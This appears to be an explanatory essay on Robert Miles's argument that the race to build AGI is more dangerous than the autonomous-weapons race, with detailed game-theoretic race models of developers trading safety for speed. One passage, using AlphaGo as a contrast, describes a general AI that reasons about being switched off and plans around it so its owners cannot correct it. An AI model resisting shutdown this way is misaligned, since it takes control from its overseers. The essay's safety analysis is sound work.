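# Robert Miles on the race to build AGI as the other "killer robot arms race"

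## The 2017 video and its comparison with the autonomous-weapons race

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and artificial intelligence companies warned the United Nations of an arms race in autonomous weapons, which newspapers call killer robots. These weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The best-known signatory was Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. Robert Miles, a British science communicator, replied with a short YouTube video titled "The other 'Killer Robot Arms Race' Elon Musk should worry about". The video is about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Miles argued that the AGI race is more dangerous than the weapons race because it rewards whoever takes the least care.

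### The open letter of August 2017

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, was a key organiser of the letter and released it at a large AI conference in Melbourne. His university's press release, *Killer robots* (2017), on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, gives a count of 116 founders from 26 countries, but the institute's page for the letter shows 110 signatures. The letter was the first joint position AI and robotics companies had taken on the subject. Until then, only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban.

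The founders' request was milder than the coverage suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) addressed the states that belong to a treaty restricting mines, blinding lasers and other especially cruel weapons. It asked them to find ways to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, protect civilians from misuse, and avoid the weapons' destabilising effects. The word "ban" appears in the press release but not in the letter, and *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017) described the letter as the "more circumspect" of the two. The states had recently set up a group of governmental experts to discuss autonomous weapons, but its first meeting, due on August 21, was cancelled because a few governments had not paid their contributions.

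Armed forces are the competitors in the autonomous-weapons race. The founders feared wars on a larger scale than before, fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". One drafter of an earlier letter, which Musk had also signed, argued in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) that an arms race in such weapons would make wars more likely and their escalation steeper. The Pentagon had already requested $12–15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Arms Race Principle* (2017).

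The letter was only about weapons, but Musk, who later founded his own AI company, already knew that the danger went beyond them. Segarra (2017), in *Elon Musk*, reported a tweet from the week before the letter in which Musk rated the risk from AI above the risk from North Korea.

### The argument of the video

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. According to Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, he left a PhD in AI partway through in 2011 to concentrate on explaining AI safety. He gained an audience on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and then started his own channel. Lethal Intelligence, in *Curb your AI safety*, points to a 2023 Computerphile video in which he returned to the arms race.

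His argument in the 2017 video comes down to five premises. The wording and the division into steps are a reconstruction, not a quotation.

1. The first developer to build AGI gains a very large advantage.
2. Building AGI safely takes extra time and effort.
3. A developer that skimps on safety is therefore likelier to be first.
4. An unsafe AGI could be a disaster for everyone, its builder included.
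5. Competition to be first therefore raises the chance of disaster.

This pattern is usually called a race to the bottom. Each party lowers its safety standard because the others do or may, until all of them are worse off. This can happen even if no developer is malicious or unusually reckless. Each may prefer that everyone take care, but still cut corners because it cannot count on the others to do so.

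The most open question here is how large the first builder's advantage would be. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in slides from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, described present-day AI as many different competitions with changing leaders, and asked, without answering, whether AGI would bring a different dynamic with "no room for many winners" once it seems imminent. Marek Rosa, who founded the Czech company GoodAI and had signed the 2017 letter, and his colleagues Afanasjeva and Millership thought it unlikely that continued progress in AI would by itself set off a winner-takes-all race, but they did not rule one out. They also relayed the worry that such a race could tempt developers to neglect safety procedures or break agreements with one another in order to move first. If several developers can share the gains, coming second matters less and they are under less pressure to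 skimp on safety.

The claim that safety takes extra work is easier to defend. In an interview with Greenberg (2021), *AI Safety and Solutions*, Miles said that nobody has a strong technical account of why current methods will produce systems that reliably do what people want, and that AI safety is the work of making such an account possible. A developer can build a powerful system without doing that work. Some of the work surely pays for itself, since customers do not want an unreliable product. But the argument requires only that some of it does not, and in a close race even a modest amount of such work could decide who finishes first. A developer with a long lead can use some of it for safety and still win. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how much a lead matters, among other things, in their 2013 model, "Racing to the Precipice".

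The claim about disaster depends on the system being general. Miles explained this to Greenberg using AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. AlphaGo's domain is limited to the board, so when it misbehaves its owners can switch it off and adjust it. A system whose domain is the world at large can reason about being switched off and plan around it, much as AlphaGo plans around an opponent's move. If its goals differ from its owners' goals and it is more capable than they are, they may not be able to turn it off and try again.

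Even if an unsafe AGI would ruin its builder too, self-interest is not enough to make developers in a race careful, because a developer's caution protects it only if it wins. If it slows down and a careless rival finishes first, it suffers the rival's disaster anyway or, if the rival is lucky, loses the prize to them. Each developer therefore weighs some added risk from its own haste against the risk of leaving the outcome to somebody it trusts less.

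### Which race is the more dangerous

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that an AGI race is dangerous. The comparison in the video's title needs separate support. In both races, competitors face pressure to give up safeguards that slow them down. Rodriguez, in a summary of her podcast interview on AI in war, notes that competitive pressure might force militaries to hand control to machines, even though humans steer most of them today. An army that keeps a person in the loop reacts more slowly than one that does not, just as a careful developer ships later than a careless one. The two races differ in what happens when things go wrong.

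The two races differ first in who gets hurt. Autonomous weapons harm their users' targets and people nearby. The toll could be enormous. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the 2017 letter, described "vast swarms of lethal microdrones" in the press release as new weapons of mass destruction. The harm could also spread well beyond the battlefield if autonomous systems drew nuclear powers into a war, or if AI entered nuclear command systems, a particular worry of Rodriguez's guest. Still, most of the ways these weapons could cause a global catastrophe involve a war that governments have some chance of stopping. In Miles's scenario, the harm reaches everyone directly, without an enemy or a war.

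The races differ more sharply in whether the owner can expect obedience. A state that builds an autonomous weapon expects to command it, and the danger is largely that it will succeed, whereas with AGI the main doubt is whether the system will obey its owner. The founders did mention that attackers could hack the weapons "to behave in undesirable ways". That loss of control would be serious but limited, because the weapon has a finite stock of ammunition and a narrow set of abilities, and its owner can withdraw the model from service.

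Winning therefore means something different in each race. In an online discussion of the 2013 race model, *AI arms race*, one participant thought the model looked a lot like the race for nuclear weapons. Another disagreed because the world had that race without being destroyed, it is unclear what safety the competitors would have skimped on, and "coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad". An autonomous-weapons race is similar in this respect, since the leader gains an advantage over its rivals, though perhaps not for long. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, a roboticist complained that the major powers look only at the military benefits and ignore what happens when rivals catch up. In *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy grants that advanced AI strengthens the army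 that has it, but argues that once the system is an uncontrolled superintelligence, far more capable than any human, "it doesn't matter who builds them". He concludes that a country which understood this would not build one. His argument undercuts the fear of falling behind, and it also explains why the race is so dangerous among competitors who have not understood it.

The comparison is less one-sided on verification. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to distinguish a drone that a human pilots from one that pilots itself, and the difference may be in software that an inspector cannot see from outside. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* describes machine-made decisions to kill as a "bright red line" that most people would support, and proposes that states use cryptographic proofs to show that a human had been in control. A treaty on AGI could track something more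 visible, because training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, but the means of tracking them are not ready. Clark, in his AI newsletter, quotes researchers who studied what a halt to dangerous AI development would require. They want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, since the infrastructure has to exist before anyone needs it and delay makes the job harder. Both treaties would be hard to police, but a violation of the AGI treaty would probably matter more, since a single cheat could be enough to cause the disaster Miles describes, while a single cheat with autonomous drones would gain a military edge.

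Miles therefore has the stronger case on severity, if his fourth premise is right. The letter's supporters instead judged the threat by how soon it would arrive. Ryan Gariepy, the founder of Clearpath Robotics and the first to sign, said in the press release that autonomous weapons were "on the cusp of development right now", unlike other forms of AI that remained science fiction. Walsh (2017), in *Beware the Killer Robots*, likewise called them a clear and present danger and predicted an arms race if they were not banned. Morris thought that race was arguably already under way, with Raytheon, BAE Systems and other arms makers offering or developing autonomous systems or their precursors. The founders also stressed that adopting autonomous weapons would be hard to reverse. A weapon that is cheap, widely held and built into military planning is difficult to abolish, so the time to act is before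 armies depend on it.

In 2017 this was a good reason to put weapons first. A harm that is certain and approaching can deserve more immediate attention than a larger one that may never happen. The reason has weakened since, because few people who work on AI in late 2026 would still call AGI science fiction. But Miles's argument doesn't make autonomous weapons less urgent than the founders thought. He ranks the two races by how much damage they could do, and governments can work on both.

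### Bogosian's case against a campaign for a ban

Kyle Bogosian went further than Miles and argued, in a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people who worry about AI should not campaign against autonomous weapons at all. Drawing on his service in a field artillery unit, he wrote that soldiers rarely deliberate over each killing. They follow rules of engagement, and in an artillery bombardment an observer, a fire direction centre and a gun crew each do one part of the job. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were faulty. Engineers could likewise be blamed for a faulty weapon, so he saw no special moral gap in killing by machine.

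As an undergraduate, Bogosian had tried to calculate whether robots would make war more frequent by reducing the loss of soldiers' lives. Assuming that civilians make up half of war deaths, he found that robots would raise total casualties only if governments valued the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines at more than a third of the total cost of a war. Below that threshold, casualties would fall. He thought the outcome could be better in wars of national security and worse in foreign interventions. He also noted that remotely controlled vehicles spare soldiers' lives just as well, so a ban on autonomy alone would not remove the temptation to go to war. On escalation, he granted that machines react faster but argued that a government can accept compensation for a wrecked machine more easily than for a dead soldier.

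Bogosian's remaining points concern the race to AGI that Miles described. He doubted that a weapons ban would slow it, because AGI would have so many civilian uses and no military then appeared to be at the cutting edge of machine learning. Nor did he much mind if weapons sped up AI, since faster progress could help humanity avoid other risks. He also thought armed forces were a good place to develop safety and ethics standards for AI elsewhere, because they test their equipment rigorously and under outside scrutiny. He disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army, so readers may discount this last point a little.

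In the replies, one commenter raised two objections, the first being that autonomous weapons could greatly lower the cost of killing. Within a decade, the commenter argued, they might be by far the cheapest form of terrorism, for instance as insect-sized drones carrying toxins or explosives. Bogosian answered that a bullet already costs only a quarter of a dollar, and that the same technology would give security services cheap surveillance drones. The rejoinder was that the main cost of shooting someone is labour, which an autonomous weapon saves. This is convincing, because one person can fire only so many bullets and a weapon that needs no operator removes that limit.

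The second objection was that the more AI matters militarily, the harder it becomes for states to share information and coordinate on its development, which might be bad for safety. Bogosian replied that military secrecy need not affect civilian work, just as secret warship designs do not make cruise liners less safe. He added that in the 2013 race model, uncertainty about rivals' capabilities makes the outcome safer. This answers only half of the objection, because even if ignorance of a rival's progress may make a race safer, states that hide their work from each other will also find it harder to agree on a common safety standard or check that others follow it.

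### The weapons talks and military use of general-purpose AI

Diplomacy has moved slowly. In December 2016 the 123 states then in the convention agreed unanimously to begin formal discussions, and 19 of them wanted an outright ban. Five years later the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a new treaty with legally binding rules, and the Future of Life Institute's *Special Newsletter Slaughterbots Sequel* (2021) endorsed that position. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) reported that the members met in Geneva that December and failed to agree on a ban. It called the meeting perhaps the last chance to prevent an arms race. The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers can block an agreement. The United States alone had budgeted $18 billion for autonomous weapons between 2016 and 2020.

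The two races have since moved closer together. In 2017 Bogosian could treat them as separate because the best research took place in universities and technology companies, while armed forces tried to adopt existing techniques. Armed forces are still doing that, but they now also want to adopt the general-purpose models of the companies that are trying to build AGI. Rodriguez's guest prefers to call the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition" instead of an arms race, since AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. On that view, the military that puts commercial AI to use fastest gains the advantage.

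A dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, brought this into the open. On February 27, the Future of Life Institute published a response to what it called the Department of War's ultimatum. In it, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, argued that the public's protection should not depend on rules a company sets for itself, and urged lawmakers to write the red lines into law. His argument has the same structure as Miles's. If each developer sets its own limits on military use, one that keeps to them risks losing the customer to a rival that does not. A law that binds all developers would remove that risk.

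The overlap also strengthens the objection that Bogosian answered with his cruise-liner analogy. The analogy works as long as warships and liners have different designs. When an army and the public use versions of the same model, a government has military reasons to keep that model's abilities secret and to resist any agreement that would slow its development.

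## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

The last of Miles's five premises, that competition to be first raises the chance of disaster, should follow from the other four. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already worked out when it does. Their eight-page report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute requires little more than school algebra. *AI and Society* published a journal version in 2016.

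### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capability is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

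Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.6. A weaker rival with a capability of 1.0 chooses a safety level of 0.3, scores 0.7 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 70%, but it would have been 10% if the stronger team had won.

Going from no precautions to total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ determines how much that point matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which later extended the model to study profit-sharing, describes μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If μ is 10, differences in skill usually decide the race and skimping on safety gains little. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them, regardless of skill.

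A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace high enmity to two sources. First, the competitors may already be hostile. The United States overlooked some of Robert Oppenheimer's concerns about the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and it would presumably have taken fewer risks in a race with Britain. Second, the technology may be so powerful that losing is dangerous in itself. Even bitter rivals would not skip many precautions to field a slightly better fighter jet. Miles's comparison of the two races is partly a claim about e, since losing matters more if the technology is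 AGI.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams could reach it gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others, until none would gain from a further cut. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

### What the teams choose

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it. Since all teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

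Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost arises in the races it would have won anyway, a fraction 1/n of them, where a disaster is now likelier by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

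se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more and every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

A team gains less from cutting safety when s is already low, because winning with a dangerous AI is not worth much. The teams therefore stop cutting before s reaches zero, except in the extreme case where capability counts for nothing. *Superintelligence 28*, the notes and discussion of a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, makes the same point. If safety had only drawbacks, nobody would invest in it even without competition. A team that makes no effort on safety is racing to take over a world worth nothing, and would often do better to accept a lower chance of winning something valuable. A race thus leads to less safety than the teams would like, but not necessarily to none.

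In the second case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, and the cost of a cut is ε times that. Setting the cost equal to the gain and cancelling leaves e(n − 1)s = (1 − s′)x, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1.

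With two teams and full enmity, each team's safety level is half its capability, so the weaker team takes more risks. The more capable team still wins, because its extra caution offsets only part of its advantage.

In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and all that matters is the margin Δ between the best team and the second. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must go just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if es is greater than Δ. The leader can raise its safety until that point without losing the race, so it chooses

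s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

For example, if the margin is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than coming second.

Armstrong and colleagues then average the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. With private information, the chance of disaster is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) if it is not. With public information, it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e, and for a larger μ one adds (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). The formulas give these chances of disaster:

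| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The second row shows how much the teams lose by racing. With no information, all five choose a safety level of 0.4, so each has an 8% chance of building a successful AI. If all five took full precautions, each would have a 20% chance, with no disasters. But if only one team takes full precautions, the main effect is to make its less careful rivals more likely to win.

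### Why rivals, enmity and information raise the risk

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams have no information, a team's own safety cuts harm it only if it wins. With more teams, it is less likely to win, but cutting safety still raises its chances by the same amount. When information is public, adding teams shrinks the average margin between the best team and the second. That margin is μ/(n + 1) with n teams, so it halves when the number of teams goes from two to five. A leader with a smaller margin can take fewer safety precautions without losing its lead.

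Adding teams can reduce the chance of disaster only under private information. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When μ is that high, only the weakest teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. But when μ is 2, all five teams are weak enough to take risks, and the chance of disaster rises from 19% with two teams to 44% with five.

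Lower enmity makes every cut in safety less worthwhile, because the prize for overtaking a rival is se. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* puts this in terms of a developer's values. A developer who thinks a rival's victory would serve those values better than an accident would may decide that a better chance of winning isn't worth the loss of safety.

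The effect of information surprised the model's builders. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation, while a team that knows more can cut corners in the situations where that helps it. With private information, cutting corners helps a weak team, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, and for large μ the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, cutting corners helps whenever the two best teams are close, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

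The report's abstract, however, overstates the result when it says that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The last row of the table is a counterexample, as the body of the report acknowledges. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only 0.67 when it does not know its rival's capability, because the rival might be nearly as capable. If capabilities are public, a leader with a margin of 0.5 or more takes full precautions, and a quarter of races have such a leader. The formulas imply that for any enmity below 1, public information is safer than private information once μ is small enough. Bogosian's claim that uncertainty about rivals makes the race safer therefore holds only for some races. The claim is weaker still when luck plays a part, since Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is then safer unless small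 leads decide the outcome.

The model's most robust result, that complete ignorance is safest, is also the hardest to apply. Developers cannot forget what they have learned about their own progress, and most would not want to.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes Miles's first four premises. The winner takes the prize, and e measures how much the other teams mind losing. Safety slows a team down because its score is c − s, so a team that skimps on safety is more likely to win. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, including the winner. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster need not end humanity, as long as it hurts all competitors equally, as a complete ban on the technology after an accident might.

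His fifth premise therefore follows from the model only under some conditions. Two uninformed teams with μ = 2 satisfy all four assumptions and still take full precautions. Competition is dangerous when skill matters little compared with skimping on precautions, when the teams badly want to beat one another, and usually when there are many teams. Neither μ nor e has an agreed value for AGI, so the percentages in the table illustrate how the risk changes but do not predict its size.

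Several of the model's simplifications probably make the race look worse than a real one would be. The model has no regulator and no penalty for carelessness, and the teams cannot make agreements. They all choose their safety levels once, at the same time, so no team can slow down after a frightening test result or respond if a rival does. A real developer might sharply increase its spending on safety once its leaders believed their next system could be catastrophic.

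Other simplifications make the race look safer than a real one might be. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a real developer in third place might also release something dangerous. Each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, while real developers may be overconfident. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, which would describe competitors who would rather see a disaster than see a rival win. Finally, they give all teams the same enmity, although a developer may trust one competitor and dread another, and such differences could raise or lower the risk.

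Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who commented for *Superintelligence 28* on Bostrom's account of the race, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well. He saw its main value in testing assumptions and prompting richer models. This seems fair to the numbers but a little hard on the central result, because we don't need realistic numbers to see how sensible competitors can reason their way into a danger that none of them wants.

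### Whether safety and usefulness go together

Brundage had a more serious doubt about the minus sign in c − s, which makes safety reduce performance. An AI that ignores its instructions or behaves unpredictably is not much use, so a developer has to make its product safe in some respects to make it work. He suggested that customers might reward ethical companies, and that systems that work closely with people over long periods might need to be safe to be capable at all. The best developers might then invest heavily in safety out of self-interest.

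The model can account for part of this. If safety improves performance enough to make up half of what a team loses by it, total safety sets the team back half a point instead of one, which has the same effect as doubling μ. For five uninformed teams at full enmity, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If safety improved performance enough to make up the whole loss, teams would have no reason to skimp on it, so there would be no race to the bottom.

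The best reply is that some safety work puts a developer at a net disadvantage, and Miles's argument requires only that. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom suggests that a method for controlling the AI might need six more months of design and testing after the rest of the system is fully functional, or that a safe version might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a developer that accepts either handicap may lose its lead to someone less careful, and the more competitors there are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards. A developer with a large lead could pause, or run the slower system until it finds a better method.

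One participant in the reading group answered Brundage differently, arguing for a focus on cases with bad incentives because the others need less help. This is sensible advice about priorities, but it doesn't show how common those cases are. Bostrom's examples are hypothetical too, and they show only that safety work that puts a developer at a disadvantage could exist. Race models still tend to assume that it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, includes an "alignment tax", meaning that safety testing slows a developer down.

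Commercial pressure reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. It does little about a fault that stays hidden until the system is powerful enough to cause a disaster, because a developer can sell the system profitably until then.

### How the authors would make the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues base their proposals on the model's variables. They see little hope of changing μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but suggest steering research towards technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They also expect only limited influence over what teams know about each other. Secrecy would help when enmity or μ is high, and sharing information would help when both are low, though they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

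Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful about reducing enmity between teams. Nations and companies could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or join forces in a single project. Better relations might even let the teams leave the Nash equilibrium by agreeing on a higher safety level than any would choose alone.

Sharing discoveries has a drawback, though. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, the race becomes closer because developers differ only in computing power and data. With public information, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, the leader's margin divided by enmity, so if sharing halves both, the winner is no safer than before. Sharing methods for making AI safe is more promising, because it can build trust without helping the runner-up catch up in capability.

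The remaining proposal is for teams to merge. Splitting them up would help only in rare cases with private information, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. According to the summary of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 28*, collaboration would also slow progress, spread ideas about safety and share the benefits more equally. The best time to start collaborating is early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most from it, but at that stage few people think the project is important enough to collaborate on.

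A software developer in the same discussion doubted that a large international project could write good software, since the best work tends to come from small teams whose members know each other well. He suggested that one such team write the code while outside teams study it and look for flaws. This would limit the number of competitors and still let other countries see the work, but it would not restrain a developer that refused to join.

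## Later models and experiments on racing and safety

In the 2013 model, the winner takes the whole prize and each team sets its safety level once, with no chance to react to the others. Later researchers have dropped these assumptions, and have also had people and language models play simplified AI races. In much of this work, competition still makes sensible players careless. But in some of the newer models, developers can slow down out of self-interest, which the 2013 model could not show.

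### Sharing the winner's profits

Developers can make losing the race less bad without merging. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, each developer promises in advance to give much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added this promise to the 2013 model by having the winner give away a share τ of the prize. Every developer values the donated part at 1 − d, where d runs from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

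If the AI works, the winner's payoff is (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) and a loser's is (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). The donation is worth the same to both, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Relative to the winner's payoff, which is now 1 − τd, enmity falls to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The leader chooses a higher safety level when enmity is lower. In the earlier example with public information, a leader with a margin of 0.2 chose a safety level of 0.4 when enmity was 0.5. If the developers pledge half the prize to causes with d = 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28 and the safety level rises to 0.72. But if they regard the causes as no better than a disaster, enmity stays at 0.5 and the safety level at 0.4, so the effect of a pledge depends on the choice of causes as well as its size.

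In this version the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no developer gives up profits that a rival would keep. Bova and colleagues find that developers have most reason to join when the race is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The weak point is enforcement, because a company with transformative AI might be able to obstruct the courts enforcing its promise. The clause also does little about enmity unrelated to money, since a rival's donations to charity would not much reassure a government that fears its military power.

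### Repeated races in which players copy success

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) let players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Unsafe players move v times as fast and save the cost of precautions. But a setback may wipe out their winnings, and an observer may catch them in any round, leaving them with nothing for that round. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Players tend to imitate whoever earns more, so the more profitable behaviour spreads.

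Suppose the final prize is large and close, and an unsafe player has a probability p of a setback that costs it its winnings. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives v times as fast, so the players do better by all being safe only when p is above 1 − 1/v. Safe play spreads only when p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v). The 3 comes from how the players divide the prize. An unsafe player wins all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe player wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

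If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more if all played safely, so regulation helps. Above 78%, players choose safety without regulation, so it adds nothing. Below 33%, regulation makes players worse off by delaying a prize that is worth the risk to them.

That last conclusion doesn't apply to Miles's race. Han and colleagues find the same zones when the players share the setback, but they do not count harm to anyone outside the race. Their model would favour haste at a 30% risk of killing everyone.

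When the prize is far off, earnings from each round matter more than finishing first. Safe players and those who copy their rivals then become dominant, provided that setbacks or detection are likely enough. In some of these long races, players are so cautious that a regulator would raise their earnings by encouraging risk. A rule that helps when AGI is near could therefore do harm when it is distant, and regulators may not know how near it is.

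### Two developers and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who look ahead instead of imitating success, and who can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than the developers' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. When it is above, both developers face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time) that can grow with its distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

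Each developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Racing at full speed instead of keeping to the threshold adds 1 − g to a developer's speed. If both race, the growth rate of each one's profit rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one races, the growth rate of its profit rises by (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how the hazard, suitably averaged over a race, compares with these two gains.

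If the hazard is below the smaller gain, the developers cannot sustain restraint, because they would lose more than they gain even if both held back. If the hazard is between the two gains, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Each developer would prefer that both hold back, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival races regardless. If the hazard is above the larger gain, a leader does better by slowing down for a while even against such a rival, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to always race at full speed. But a leader already far above the threshold may keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

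In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two gains are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. A developer slightly ahead of a rival that always races would earn only about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival caught up, but that small loss is enough to keep both racing. Even if the hazard is low, two developers who race above the threshold forever will eventually suffer a disaster.

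Faster progress on safety favours restraint, as do a higher hazard and more patient developers. Openness also favours restraint, though it often raises the risk in the 2013 model, because these developers can respond to what they see. If one speeds up, the other will too, and knowing this deters both. When developers hide new systems until release, one that speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At intermediate hazards, restraint may then survive only if the delay before the rival notices is short. An outside evaluator who reported on unreleased systems would shorten that delay.

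Openness can still backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion model in which stopping is permanent, the outcome also depends on whether each developer believes its rival is willing to stop at all. If trust is low, neither ever stops. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each developer loses little by waiting until the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

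### How much the contest adds

These models show when developers race but not how much of their haste comes from wanting to win. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three developers pass through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and slower progress gives safety research more time.

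Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly disaster rates, before a developer would accept the delay. A racing developer would require a cut of about 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, 0.50 from each developer counting only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the industry, and 0.25 from impatience for the profits. A common rule that set one pace for all three developers would require a cut of only 0.25 points, because no developer could get ahead and the rule would be based on the whole danger.

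Gan then removes the two causes of excess speed separately:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second, when the developers already count all the danger they add, closes only the remaining 39%. The average over both orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The two causes reinforce each other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap.

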